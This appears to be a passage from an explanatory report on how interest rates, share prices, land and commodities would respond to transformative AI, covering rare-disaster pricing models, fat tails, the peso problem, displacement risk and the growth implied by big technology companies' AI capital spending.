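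For the same reason, a change in yields doesn't show how strongly investors believed in transformative AI beforehand. In the example of a possible boom after ten years, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the thirty-year yield could mean that the probability of a boom had dropped either from 3% to zero or from 51.5% to 50%.

None of the three studies covers 2026, when the ten-year real yield rose by about one percentage point. If yields kept falling around model releases that year, they must have risen by more than that on the other days combined.

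## How does finance theory price rare and very large changes?

Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the average AI release, and most attempts to interpret that fall assume beliefs about growth follow a bell curve. But transformative AI might arrive as a rare and very large change, which a bell curve describes badly. Economists have a separate theory for such events, which they developed from the 1980s onwards, mainly to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets.

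### The effect of a single event

Suppose that each year brings a small probability, p, of an event that multiplies everyone's consumption by k. If the event doesn't happen, an extra dollar next year is worth about as much as one today. If it does, the extra dollar is worth k^(−γ) times as much, where γ (gamma) is risk aversion. The average is (1 − p) + p × k^(−γ). The price of a safe bond is proportional to that average, so the event changes the safe interest rate by approximately:

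change in rate ≈ p × (1 − k^(−γ))

When p = 1% and γ = 4, the chance that consumption triples raises the rate by about one percentage point, because an extra dollar would then be worth 1/81 as much. The chance of a 25% fall in consumption lowers the rate by about two points, because the dollar would be worth 3.2 times as much. If consumption would instead halve, the dollar would be worth 16 times as much, and the chance of this lowers the rate by 15 points. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, for other values of γ.

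| Event with a 1% annual chance | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption rises tenfold | +0.90 | +0.99 | +1.00 |
| Consumption triples | +0.67 | +0.89 | +0.99 |
| Consumption falls by 25% | −0.33 | −0.78 | −2.16 |
| Consumption halves | −1 | −3 | −15 |
| Consumption falls by 90% | −9 | −99 | −9,999 |

(With annual compounding, the fifteen-point fall would be about thirteen.)

The chance of a boom can raise the rate by at most its annual probability, p, because an extra dollar cannot be worth less than nothing. With γ = 4, a tripling of consumption produces 99% of the maximum effect, so expecting a thousandfold increase instead makes little difference. The chance of a fall in consumption can lower the rate without limit. A one-in-a-million annual chance of losing 90% of consumption lowers it by one percentage point, which cancels the effect of a 1% annual chance of unlimited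 abundance. The chance of extinction raises the rate by p, just as the chance of unlimited abundance does.

Suppose an AI breakthrough has a 1% chance of arriving each year and would probably triple consumption, but might halve it. With γ = 4, a 6% chance that a breakthrough halves consumption is enough to leave the safe rate unchanged, even though a breakthrough would still multiply consumption by about 2.8 on average.

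A higher perceived risk of a disaster that people survive could also explain the fall in yields around AI releases. With γ = 4, raising the annual chance that consumption will halve by about one in 15,000 would lower the rate by 0.098 percentage points at every maturity. Andrews and Farboodi distinguish survivable disasters from outcomes that make money worthless, but the equation they use to interpret the fall has no term for a survivable disaster. The disaster also doesn't have to affect everyone. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers AI that raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's by a quarter.

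All these figures rely on the standard formula for well-being, in which a γ of 4 forces σ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, to be 0.25. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use a formula that separates the two. If σ is 1, the effect of a rare event becomes approximately:

change in rate ≈ p × (k^(1−γ) − k^(−γ))

With p = 1% and γ = 4, a tripling now raises the rate by only 0.02 percentage points, while a halving still lowers it by eight percentage points. Very risk-averse people give little weight to a small chance of a boom, so it hardly affects how much they save. The true effect may therefore be well below the upper limit of p. In Wachter and Wachter's AI calibration, the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point, but they warn that economists do not yet understand well how risks affect interest rates.

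### Disasters and the equity premium

The theory began with a puzzle that Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott described in 1985. If consumption growth follows a bell curve, the equity premium on a claim to total consumption is γ times the variance of growth. With γ = 4 and a standard deviation of two percentage points, the premium is 0.16 percentage points a year. The actual premium in rich countries has been around seven percentage points, which would require a γ of 175, and someone that averse to risk would turn down almost any gamble.

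Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, showed that a small chance of an economic crash could explain both the high returns on shares and the low returns on safe assets. In a crash, shares would lose most of their value just when people most needed the money, while safe assets would keep theirs. Many economists were unconvinced because they thought the model's crashes were unrealistically large and frequent.

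Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, looked for such crashes in 35 countries, counting every cumulative fall in output per person of at least 15%, whether it took one year or several. He found 60 in the twentieth century, mostly during the world wars and the Great Depression, which implies a 1.7% chance per country per year. The average fall was 29%. US output fell by 31% between 1929 and 1933, and German and Greek output each fell by 64% during or just after the Second World War.

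Barro put these figures into a model in which companies have half as much debt as equity. The table shows the results for different disaster probabilities and levels of risk aversion.

| Annual chance of a disaster | Risk aversion | Real return on government bills | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| 1.7% | 4 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| 2.5% | 4 | −0.7% | 7.8% |
| 1.7% | 3 | 6.1% | 2.4% |

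From 1954 to 2004, bills in the G7 countries returned an average of 1.7% a year and the equity premium was 7%. The model comes much closer to these figures with disasters than without them. It also offers a reason why real interest rates in the United States were low during the Second World War even though the government was borrowing heavily. In the model, people who fear disaster want to save despite the low return.

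Government bills carry some risk in this model because Barro assumes that governments partly default in 40% of disasters, usually by letting inflation erode their debts. In the Second World War, bills lost an average of 18% a year in real terms in the five countries for which he gives both share and bill returns. The risk of default weakens the effect of disasters on interest rates. If a bond loses half its value when consumption halves, a 1% annual chance of this lowers its promised rate by seven percentage points, compared with fifteen for a bond that pays in full.

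The results depend heavily on a few extreme cases. Ten of the 60 contractions were falls of 45% or more, all connected with the Second World War. For a bond that never defaults, with γ = 4, those ten account for almost three quarters of the total effect on the safe rate, and Germany and Greece alone account for 29%. The results are also sensitive to small changes in measurement. When Barro adjusted the contractions for the ordinary growth each country had missed, the average fall rose from 29% to 35%, and the return on bills dropped from 3.5% to −2%.

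A constant risk of disaster cannot explain why share prices move so much from year to year. Xavier Gabaix therefore built a model in which the expected damage to each asset changes over time, and Jessica Wachter built one in which the probability of a disaster changes. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, which extends the data to 28 countries for consumption and 40 for output, also attributes volatile share prices partly to changing disaster risk.

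These models explain more but are harder to check. In Barro's table, raising the annual chance of a disaster from 1.7% to 2.5% lowers the return on bills by more than four percentage points. Yet Barro needed a century of data from 35 countries to estimate the 1.7%, so no economic statistics could confirm that it had risen to 2.5% since last year.

### Rare booms

Barro considered adding booms as likely and as large as the disasters, and found that they made little difference to his results. Jerry Tsai and Jessica Wachter nevertheless studied rare booms in 2016, because some companies would gain far more from one than others. Booms also affect the equity premium differently from the safe rate. For an asset whose payoff rises and falls in proportion to consumption, a rare event adds approximately:

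extra premium ≈ p × (k − 1) × (1 − k^(−γ))

The result is positive whether k is above or below 1. With p = 1% and γ = 4, a possible halving adds 7.5 percentage points to the premium and a possible tripling adds 2 points. Investors demand compensation even when the possible change is a gain, because the asset pays most when they have less need for the money.

The ceiling on the safe rate does not apply to the premium. If the boom would raise consumption tenfold instead of threefold, the premium rises from two percentage points to nine, while the safe rate hardly changes. The size of a possible boom therefore matters much more to shareholders than to bondholders.

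### Fat tails

The worst contraction in Barro's data was 64%. With relative risk aversion of γ = 4, an extra dollar is worth on average about eight times as much in one of his disasters as in normal times. Adding a single 90% collapse to his 60 cases would raise that average to about 170. Bond prices therefore depend heavily on events worse than any in the record, and on how quickly the probability of such events falls as their severity increases.

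Suppose consumption has a 0.1% chance each year of falling to half its current level, and each further halving is one tenth as likely as the one before. With γ = 4, each halving makes an extra dollar 16 times as valuable.

| Consumption falls to | Annual chance | Value of an extra dollar | Fall in the safe rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.1% | 16 | 1.50 points | 1.50 points |
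| 1/4 | 0.01% | 256 | 2.55 points | 4.05 points |
| 1/8 | 0.001% | 4,096 | 4.10 points | 8.15 points |
| 1/16 | 0.0001% | 65,536 | 6.55 points | 14.70 points |

Each row adds more to the total than the one above, even though its outcome is a tenth as likely. If the table went on forever, the total would be infinite and the interest rate impossible. A modest difference in risk aversion changes this result. With γ = 3, each halving makes a dollar only eight times as valuable, so the total never exceeds 3.9 points and the interest rate stays ordinary.

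Data from ordinary times are little help in estimating the probabilities in the lower rows. Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang inferred the size of catastrophes from US data for 1947 to 2008, a period without a disaster on Barro's scale. According to a passage quoted in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, they found that a shock should occur about every 1.4 years, with an average loss of only 4%. Their distribution implies a 1.7% annual chance of losing at least 15%, the same as Barro's, but it puts the annual chance of losing at least half at about one in 13 million. Eight of Barro's 60 contractions were that large, which makes the chance about one in 440. The two estimates therefore differ by a factor of about 30,000 for the disasters that matter most.

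The economist Martin Weitzman showed that the problem gets worse when investors don't know the variance of growth. Suppose growth follows a bell curve. Investors have to estimate its variance from past growth, and they should allow for the possibility that the true variance is higher than the past suggests. Averaging over the possible variances turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution, which has "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. Far enough into the lower tail, each further halving of consumption is almost as likely as the one before, so the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite for any positive γ and any finite amount of data. John Geweke had shown in 2001 that the standard formula easily produces infinite results of this kind.

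To obtain a finite answer, Weitzman (2005), in *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"*, imposed an upper limit on the variance. He proved that for any positive equity premium, there is a limit that produces it, however much data investors have. Weitzman (2007), in *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles*, concluded that prices remain sensitive to people's initial beliefs even after endless observation. He regarded this as a solution to the equity premium puzzle, since one could infer from the premium what limit investors had in mind. But because the theory can match any positive premium, its match with the actual premium is only weak evidence for it.

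*Marty Weitzman on the equity premium* (2004), a blog post about an early version of the paper, questions whether the explanation would work if people knew roughly how fast an economy could grow in the long run. But a limit on average growth does not remove the infinity, which comes from not knowing the variance.

### Can one avoid the infinity?

A better objection is that the infinity comes from outcomes nobody could experience. In Weitzman's distribution, larger falls in consumption at first contribute less to the price of a bond, because they are so unlikely. They begin to contribute more only when consumption drops below a certain fraction of today's level:

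turning point ≈ e^(−(n + 1)/γ)

Here n is the number of years of data. With n = 100 and γ = 4, the turning point is about one hundred-billionth of current consumption. Realistic limits on volatility rule out such cases. In *Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?*, these limits keep every price finite, and uncertainty about the variance then has a negligible effect.

This is reassuring if the economy keeps behaving as it has for the past century. But with only five relevant years of data, the turning point is 22% of current consumption, a level people in a rich country could survive. If AI transformed the economy, most past growth figures would be a poor guide to its volatility, and investors might be closer to having five years of relevant data than a hundred.

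Another possible solution is to change the formula for well-being. When γ is 1 or more, the standard formula lets well-being fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Setting a minimum level of well-being would limit what a person would sacrifice to avoid disaster, but it would not necessarily make bond prices finite. For example, if well-being equals the square root of consumption, it cannot fall below zero, but marginal utility still rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. To guarantee finite bond prices, the formula must limit marginal utility as well.

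A floor on consumption keeps the effect of rare disasters on the safe rate finite, but the size of the effect depends on where the floor is. The floor exists because people who fall below subsistence die, and money is then worthless to them. Suppose someone who spends $40,000 a year could survive on $2,000. With relative risk aversion of γ = 4, an extra dollar can be worth at most 160,000 times as much as today, and a one-in-a-million annual chance of falling to the floor lowers the safe rate by 16 percentage points. If the person could survive on $800, the same chance would lower it by 625 percentage points.

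People also can't pay more for protection than they have. The pricing formula gives the value of a tiny extra claim to someone with no protection, and that value drops quickly as they buy more. Someone who owned a truly safe claim to $2,000 a year would already be sure of at least that much income. People can also store food and fuel, so real interest rates are unlikely to fall much further below zero than the annual cost of storage, as a percentage of the goods' value.

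Real yields of about 3% suggest that investors are not pricing bonds as the table of halvings would require. They may think such disasters are less likely, or expect bonds to become worthless if one occurs. They may also be less risk-averse than the formula assumes. We cannot tell from bond prices alone which explanation is right.

### The peso problem

Economists call it a peso problem when prices look wrong because they reflect the risk of an event that did not happen during the period under study. The term comes from Mexico, which fixed its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar in 1954. By the early 1970s the rate still had not changed, yet peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, so investors holding dollars seemed to be missing an easy profit. In 1976 Mexico abandoned the fixed rate, and the peso soon lost more than a third of its value.

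An event with a 1% annual chance has a 37% chance of not happening in a century, so investors who correctly allowed for it could look mistaken for their entire lives.

How much the absence of a rare event distorts the historical record depends on the event. In Barro's model, the equity premium is 5.4% on average and 5.9% in periods without a disaster, so the absence of disasters accounts for only about half a percentage point of the observed premium. Most of the premium compensates investors for how painful a disaster would be.

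A rare boom has the opposite effect on the record. If an asset would triple in value along with consumption, with p = 1% and γ = 4, investors require an expected return about two points above the safe rate. But the chance of a boom adds two points a year to the expected return, so in years without a boom the asset earns slightly less than a safe bond. There is a 74% chance of no boom for 30 years. A researcher looking back on those years would see a risky asset that earned no reward for its risk, and might conclude that investors had been foolishly optimistic. Tsai and Wachter used this idea to help explain why shares in fast-growing companies have had low average returns.

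Bonds can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of explosive growth raised the thirty-year yield by about a third of a percentage point. If that growth never came, lenders would collect the extra yield for 30 years, and interest rates would seem too high in hindsight. This would happen nine times out of ten even if investors had judged the odds correctly.

People can also misuse the peso problem to defend almost any price by pointing to an event that might have happened. Barro responded by looking at other countries. In his model, Americans after 1945 feared a collapse that they never experienced, but Germans, Greeks and Japanese had experienced one. Even international data probably understate the danger, since price records are often missing for the worst periods, including those when markets closed.

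No country has yet been through transformative AI, so there are no similar cases to study. The industrial revolution is the nearest precedent for a boom, but it took decades and happened long before governments sold inflation-linked bonds. Human extinction can have no precedent in market data, because a price history exists only if people survived the period it covers.

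## What would transformative AI do to share prices?

A safe bond pays the same amount however fast the economy grows, so the prospect of faster growth normally lowers its price. Companies' profits could grow along with the economy, so share prices could move either way. Their direction depends on how much the discount rate rises with faster growth and on who receives the profits.

### The market as a whole

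If dividends grow at a steady rate for ever, the Gordon formula, named after the economist Myron Gordon, gives the price of a share:

price / dividend = 1 / (r − g)

Here r is the return that investors require and g is the growth rate of dividends. If r is 6% and g is 2%, the price-dividend ratio is 25, so a share that pays $4 a year costs $100.

For the market as a whole, assume that dividends grow as fast as consumption and, for now, that there is no risk. The required return is then the interest rate from the Ramsey rule, ρ + g/σ, and the formula becomes:

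price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + (1/σ − 1)g)

The table uses pure time preference, ρ, of 2%.

| σ | 2% growth for ever | 30% growth for ever | 30% growth for twenty years, then 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 75 | No finite price | About 420 |

When σ is 0.5, news that growth will jump from 2% to 30% lowers share prices by almost 90%, before any company's profits have changed. A dividend due in ten years shows why. With 30% growth, it will be nearly 14 times as large as today's. But everyone will also consume nearly 14 times as much, so an extra dollar will add only 1/190 as much to their well-being as it does today. Even a perfectly patient investor would value that dividend at 7% of today's, compared with 82% if growth were 2%.

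When σ is 1, an extra dollar loses value as fast as dividends grow, so the ratio is always 50. When σ is 1.5, dividends grow faster than the dollar loses value. Once growth reaches 6%, the gap is large enough to offset impatience as well, and the total value of future dividends is infinite. But no economy can grow by 30% a year forever, and a twenty-year boom gives a high but finite ratio.

After the crash in the first row, dividend growth of 30% a year would bring share prices back to their old level in about eight years. Anyone who bought after the crash would earn about 62% a year, because investors who expect to be so much richer would not hold shares for less.

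Even the chance of a boom would affect prices. A 10% chance of a twenty-year boom that begins in ten years lowers the ratio from 25 to 23.5 when σ is 0.5, and raises it from 75 to about 105 when σ is 1.5.

The risk of extinction lowers share prices whatever the value of σ, because the hazard rate adds to ρ. With σ = 1, a 1% annual risk reduces the ratio from 50 to 33. Extinction and fast growth both raise interest rates but can push share prices in opposite directions. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give this as one reason to watch interest rates instead.

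### Is σ above or below 1?

Economists disagree about the value of σ. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomics papers often assume a value below 1, while asset pricing papers typically assume one above 1. Their own comparison of countries implies a value of about 1.9. They also cite a 2020 study in which Michael Best and colleagues estimated σ at 0.1, based on how borrowers choose the size of a mortgage when a slightly larger loan carries a higher interest rate.

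A σ of 0.1 cannot be right for the whole market if the simple formula holds. With ordinary growth of 2%, it implies a real interest rate of 22% and a price-dividend ratio of 5, which are nothing like the figures in rich countries. Halperin said in March 2026 that 1 is a reasonable benchmark, though the best microeconomic estimates are lower (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)). The economist John Cochrane has argued that in practice higher growth lowers share prices, according to the post by Chow and colleagues. (Both the post and the 2023 paper state the condition backwards, as if a σ above 1 made prices fall. The paper's example, in which a σ of 0.1 makes them fall, agrees with the formula.)

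Risk complicates this further, because investors also require an equity premium:

price / dividend = 1 / (r + premium − g)

If growth and the interest rate rise equally, the ratio stays the same only if the premium also stays the same. With σ = 1 and ρ = 2%, a rise in the premium from two percentage points to four lowers the ratio from 25 to 17. AI could well make shares riskier and so raise the premium. In Maresca's 2026 model, the safe interest rate falls but the premium rises, so shares do not get the full benefit of the lower rate.

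### Who would receive the profits?

Dividends have so far grown as fast as the economy, but AI could make an economy much richer without making its listed companies much more profitable.

An AI that costs $10,000 a year to run might do the work of an employee who costs $100,000. If only one company sells such AI, it can charge employers nearly $100,000 and keep almost all of the $90,000 gain. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition will push the price towards $10,000, and employers will keep the gain at first. But if their rivals can buy the same AI, employers will have to cut their own prices, and the gain will go to their customers. An employer keeps the gain only if it has something rivals lack, such as valuable data or a well-known brand. Workers share in the gain if AI makes them more productive instead of replacing them.

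Governments might also take a large part of the profits. Chow and colleagues think a government might nationalise, or at least try to nationalise, a company that developed transformative AI. Companies could also limit their own profits. When Chow and colleagues wrote in 2023, OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and researchers had proposed a "Windfall Clause" under which AI companies would commit in advance to donating profits above some level.

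The profits might also go to companies whose shares the public cannot buy. If investors expected a private company to develop transformative AI next year, the main share indices might not rise, and they might fall if that company were likely to take business from listed ones.

Other profits will go to companies that nobody has founded yet. Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) found in *Drifting apart* that dividends per share of the S&P 500 had grown about two percentage points a year more slowly than the total dividends paid by all companies. The main reason is that new companies keep joining the index. An investor who wants to keep owning the whole market has to sell some existing shares to buy shares in the new companies. Over thirty years, a two-point gap reduces the investor's portion of all dividends to a little over half its original size.

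A boom could widen that gap enormously. In an extreme case, the economy grows by 30% a year, but the dividends of existing companies grow by only 2% because new companies receive all the extra profits. Let σ be 1 and ρ be 2%. If today's shareholders are also given stakes in the new companies, their consumption grows by 30% and they require a return of 32%. The price-dividend ratio of existing companies then falls from 50 to 3.3. If today's shareholders get nothing from the new companies, their consumption grows by only 2%, they accept a return of 4%, and the ratio stays at 50. A boom whose profits go to new companies therefore lowers the share prices of existing companies most if their shareholders grow rich in some other way.

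### Displacement risk

In that example, investors know in advance who will receive the gains. Usually they don't, and they would like to insure against being left out. In *Displacement risk and asset returns*, Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012) explain why they can't. Innovation creates competition for existing companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable, while many of the gains go to younger people who found new companies. Today's investors would buy a share of those future gains, but the founders can't sell stakes in companies they haven't thought of yet, and some founders may still be children or not yet born.

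This raises the stochastic discount factor, M, even when total consumption doesn't change. Suppose a wave of innovation shifts 5% of everyone's consumption to a few lucky founders. With risk aversion of γ = 4, an extra dollar becomes 23% more valuable to a typical investor. It becomes less valuable to the founders, but there are too few of them to affect the average much.

Existing companies lose profits at the same time, so their shares do badly just when most investors need money. Investors therefore demand a higher return for holding them. But they accept a lower return on shares in companies that benefit from innovation, because those shares provide a little insurance. This could explain why "growth" shares, which are expensive relative to the company's current assets or profits, have earned less than cheap "value" shares.

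The 2015 paper tried to measure these effects. It ranked companies by how well their shares did when new companies gained ground at the expense of old ones. The top tenth returned about 3.5 percentage points less per year than the bottom tenth. Gârleanu and colleagues attribute roughly a third of the equity premium between 1966 and 2012 to displacement risk. The estimates are not very precise. Displacement was also gradual in those decades, whereas transformative AI could compress it into a few years.

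### AI shares as insurance

Chen applies this reasoning to AI. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. When one occurs, total consumption rises by half, but a typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes a quarter less than before. With γ = 4, an extra dollar is then worth 3.2 times as much to the household.

Before the singularity, AI companies pay 15% of all dividends from listed companies. Afterwards, they pay 32% of a total that is 50% larger, so their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay out most when the household has lost income, and the household will pay extra for them today, much as people pay for fire insurance. It would prefer to buy stakes in the private companies that gain the most, but founders and early investors hold those.

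The table shows Chen's price-dividend ratios for different annual chances of a singularity.

| Annual chance of a singularity | Share of singularities that cause extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI ratio relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% annual chance is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. Nearly all of the difference comes from the household's fear of losing out. If its consumption instead rose by half along with everyone else's, AI shares would be only about 4% more expensive under the same equations, even though their dividends would still more than triple.

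Extinction risk narrows the gap between AI shares and other shares, because AI shares act as insurance against a singularity and insurance is worthless if nobody survives. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, AI shares pay out in only four fifths of them, and their ratio falls from 26.5 to 20.5. Other shares lose less because singularities contribute less to their value. Andrews and Farboodi could ignore extinction when comparing ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries, because it affects two payments due on the same date equally. It affects shares unequally because they pay dividends over many years, and more of the value of AI shares comes from dividends paid after the singularity.

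Chen's model gives no finite price for AI shares if the risk of a singularity is large enough. With the settings in the table and no extinction, this happens once the annual chance exceeds about 2.8%. The threshold is lower if the singularity is more severe. Chen considers one that multiplies total consumption by ten but halves the household's. The household would then want more AI shares at any price, even if the annual chance were only 0.5%.

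Real investors would not pay infinite prices, of course. Singularities can recur in the model, and each one makes the household poorer and an extra dollar more valuable to it. The model also fixes how much the household loses, no matter how many AI shares it owns, whereas real investors would need less insurance the more they bought. (A later section takes up the choice an investor faces.)

Government transfers would reduce the demand for insurance too. In the severe case, the typical household's consumption would fall by half without transfers. If the government taxed the AI owners' consumption at 30% and gave the revenue to households, the typical household would instead consume three and a half times as much as it did originally, even if over a quarter of the revenue were wasted. Investors who were sure of such a transfer would have little reason to pay extra for AI shares.

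AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen gave them a page-and-a-half outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. In the preface, Chen warns that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as stated. That mistake doesn't affect the price ratios, which follow from the model's equations.

Whether insurance explains the high price of real AI shares is less clear. Chen points out that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that part of the difference reflects faster growth in earnings. Investors who merely expected high AI profits would also pay more for AI shares. And the shares provide insurance only if the listed AI companies are among those that profit from AI. If private or future companies took their business, AI shares could fall just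 when households needed the money.

Returns could in principle distinguish the two explanations. If investors value AI shares as insurance, they should accept a lower average return on them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) instead reports that companies more exposed to AI earned higher returns from March 2024 to March 2026. But those returns may have been higher only because investors kept raising their forecasts of AI profits. AI shares would also earn high returns while growing demand for them as insurance pushed up their prices, so two years of data cannot show which explanation is right.

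### Winners and losers among companies

The evidence is clearer that AI news changes the relative value of companies. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated each company's exposure, meaning how much of its work generative AI could do, from its employees' occupations. Programmers, for example, are more exposed than health-care workers. The paper then calculated the return on buying shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and betting against the least exposed fifth.

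In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this strategy earned about 5%. That is roughly 0.44% per trading day, according to a summary of the research in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI and Finance* (2024). The gain reached 9% after four months (UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market*).

The strategy largely cancels out market-wide movements, so it cannot show whether AI made shares in general more valuable. It also concerns a single event, and other news could account for part of the gain. But Eisfeldt and colleagues found a larger effect among companies that owned more data, as one would expect if a company needs something its rivals lack to keep the benefits of AI. Data on hiring and profits after the release also suggested that companies were using AI to replace labour.

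Companies gain when AI can do their employees' work, but they may lose when it can replace their products. Both could happen to software companies. In 2026, investors worried that customers might stop paying for software subscriptions if they could have AI write the programs they needed.

In February, an essay by Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028, went viral. It described AI replacing office workers until consumer spending collapsed. Share prices fell at about the same time, though the host of the Mercatus Center interview said only that the market had "allegedly" responded to the essay. Halperin doubted the essay's economics, since somebody must receive the income from whatever the economy produces. But he thought the episode showed how far ahead investors look. He put the average wait for a payment from shares, weighted by value, at 10 or 20 years.

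On 12 June, a leading fund of North American software shares fell for the ninth trading day in a row, its longest losing streak since 2006. It lost more than 16% over the streak (凤凰网's *美国软件股二十年来最长连跌，AI扰动之忧再度来袭* (2026), "US software shares' longest losing streak in twenty years as fears of AI disruption return"). Adobe, which makes design software, fell almost 7% that day after announcing that its chief financial officer would leave.

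Software shares recovered from the fall and by early October had reached their highest level of the year, as expected earnings rose and fears of disruption eased (Sunil (2026), *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*). A week later, one software fund was 41% above its April level, according to *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan (2026)).

Small changes in belief can cause swings this large. If a company has a price-dividend ratio of 25, its required return exceeds its growth rate by four percentage points. If investors come to think that AI has an extra 0.8% chance each year of wiping out its profits, its shares should fall by about 17%. If they change their minds, the shares should recover fully. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within one percentage point, so the swings of 2026 could have been a reasonable response to weak evidence, and the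 recovery doesn't prove that the fears were wrong.

### Land, housing and commodities

If AI makes labour and machines abundant, the owners of whatever remains scarce could gain the most. Land is the obvious candidate, because AI cannot easily make more of it. Chow and colleagues think the value of land and commodities could "skyrocket" if AI can replace labour but not them. They stress that this depends on how easily producers can find substitutes, which is unknown.

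The Gordon formula also applies to land, with rent in place of dividends. With σ = 1, ρ = 2% and growth of 30%, the interest rate is 32%. If people keep spending the same share of their income on land, rents also grow by 30% a year and land sells for 50 times its annual rent, the same multiple as before the boom. If rents grow by only 10% a year, because people prefer to spend their new wealth on other things, land sells for less than five times its annual rent, so its price would fall by about 90% at first. Land prices would jump only if people spent a growing share of their income on land. That could happen if land became the main obstacle to producing more food, energy or computing. But the share cannot exceed 100%, so rents cannot outgrow the economy forever.

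The price of a house includes both land and a building, and robots might make buildings very cheap. Suppose automation lowers construction costs by 80% while land doubles in value. A $500,000 city house that is half land would then be worth $550,000. A $300,000 house in a small town, where the land accounts for only $60,000, would fall to $168,000. AI could also change which land people want. Good self-driving cars might make long commutes more bearable and reduce the premium for living near a city centre.

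Home buyers would also face higher mortgage rates. Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview that their incomes might rise fast enough to cover the payments, but that higher land prices would make housing more expensive. He could not say which effect would be larger. A buyer whose wages fell while interest rates rose would be much worse off than the average buyer.

In *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, Panageas and Garleanu (2017) argue that commercial property, commodities and private companies can protect investors against displacement. AI might weaken that protection for some kinds of property. Many office buildings house workers whom AI could replace, while land with a good electricity connection could become more valuable to data-centre companies.

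Commodities are less scarce than they look. The price of copper or oil partly reflects the cost of the labour and machinery needed to extract it, and AI could reduce that cost, find new deposits and develop substitutes. Chips and data centres can be in short supply during a boom, but companies can build more of them, so high rents for their owners are unlikely to last.

Even a commodity that is certain to become much more expensive may not be worth keeping. If the price of copper rose tenfold over twenty years, someone who stored it would earn about 12% a year before storage costs. With interest rates at 32%, they would do better to sell the copper today and lend the money. Many owners would do the same, and their sales would push down the current price.

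## What growth do share prices and AI investment imply?

Anyone who buys a share or builds a data centre relies on some forecast of growth, so economists can infer these forecasts from share prices and investment. So far, these estimates are mostly higher than economists' own predictions, but they depend heavily on assumptions about risk.

### What economists forecast

Official long-run forecasts of US growth have recently been a little under 2% a year. Most economists who have estimated AI's effect expect it to add less than one percentage point to that.

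Acemoglu's estimate is among the lowest. He estimated that AI will profitably take over a little under 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. The method counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific discovery.

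OECD economist Matthias Schiff projected at a 2026 conference that AI would add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade, according to AllMind's *AI to Boost U.S. Productivity by 0.9% Annually Over the Next Decade*. In the Kent Clark Center's poll of economists, *AI and Growth*, Olivier Blanchard thought a gain of at least half a percentage point was more likely than not. Many of the others stressed their uncertainty.

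Some technology executives expect much faster growth. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years, or grow 12% to 15% a year.

### What five companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter tried to infer expected growth from the total capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which pay for most AI data centres.

| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP |
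|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The 2026 forecast comes mostly from the companies, but the 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate.

Wachter and Wachter asked how much AI's productivity must have risen for companies just to break even on their spending on new equipment. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning is proportional to productivity.

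They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out, the companies owned equipment worth $620 billion. Now let productivity jump by a factor J. In the first year, the companies replace the usual $155 billion and buy enough to bring the total up to $620 billion × J. In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of this larger stock. Over four years they spend, in billions:

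total spending = 620 × (0.25 + (J − 1) + 0.75 × J)

Spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which gives a J of about 2.7.

This jump applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3% of US output beforehand. Multiplying 3% of the economy by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP. This gain is modest for so much investment, but still several times Acemoglu's estimate.

For the larger scenarios in the paper, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030, rather than deriving the scenarios from spending data. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will happen.

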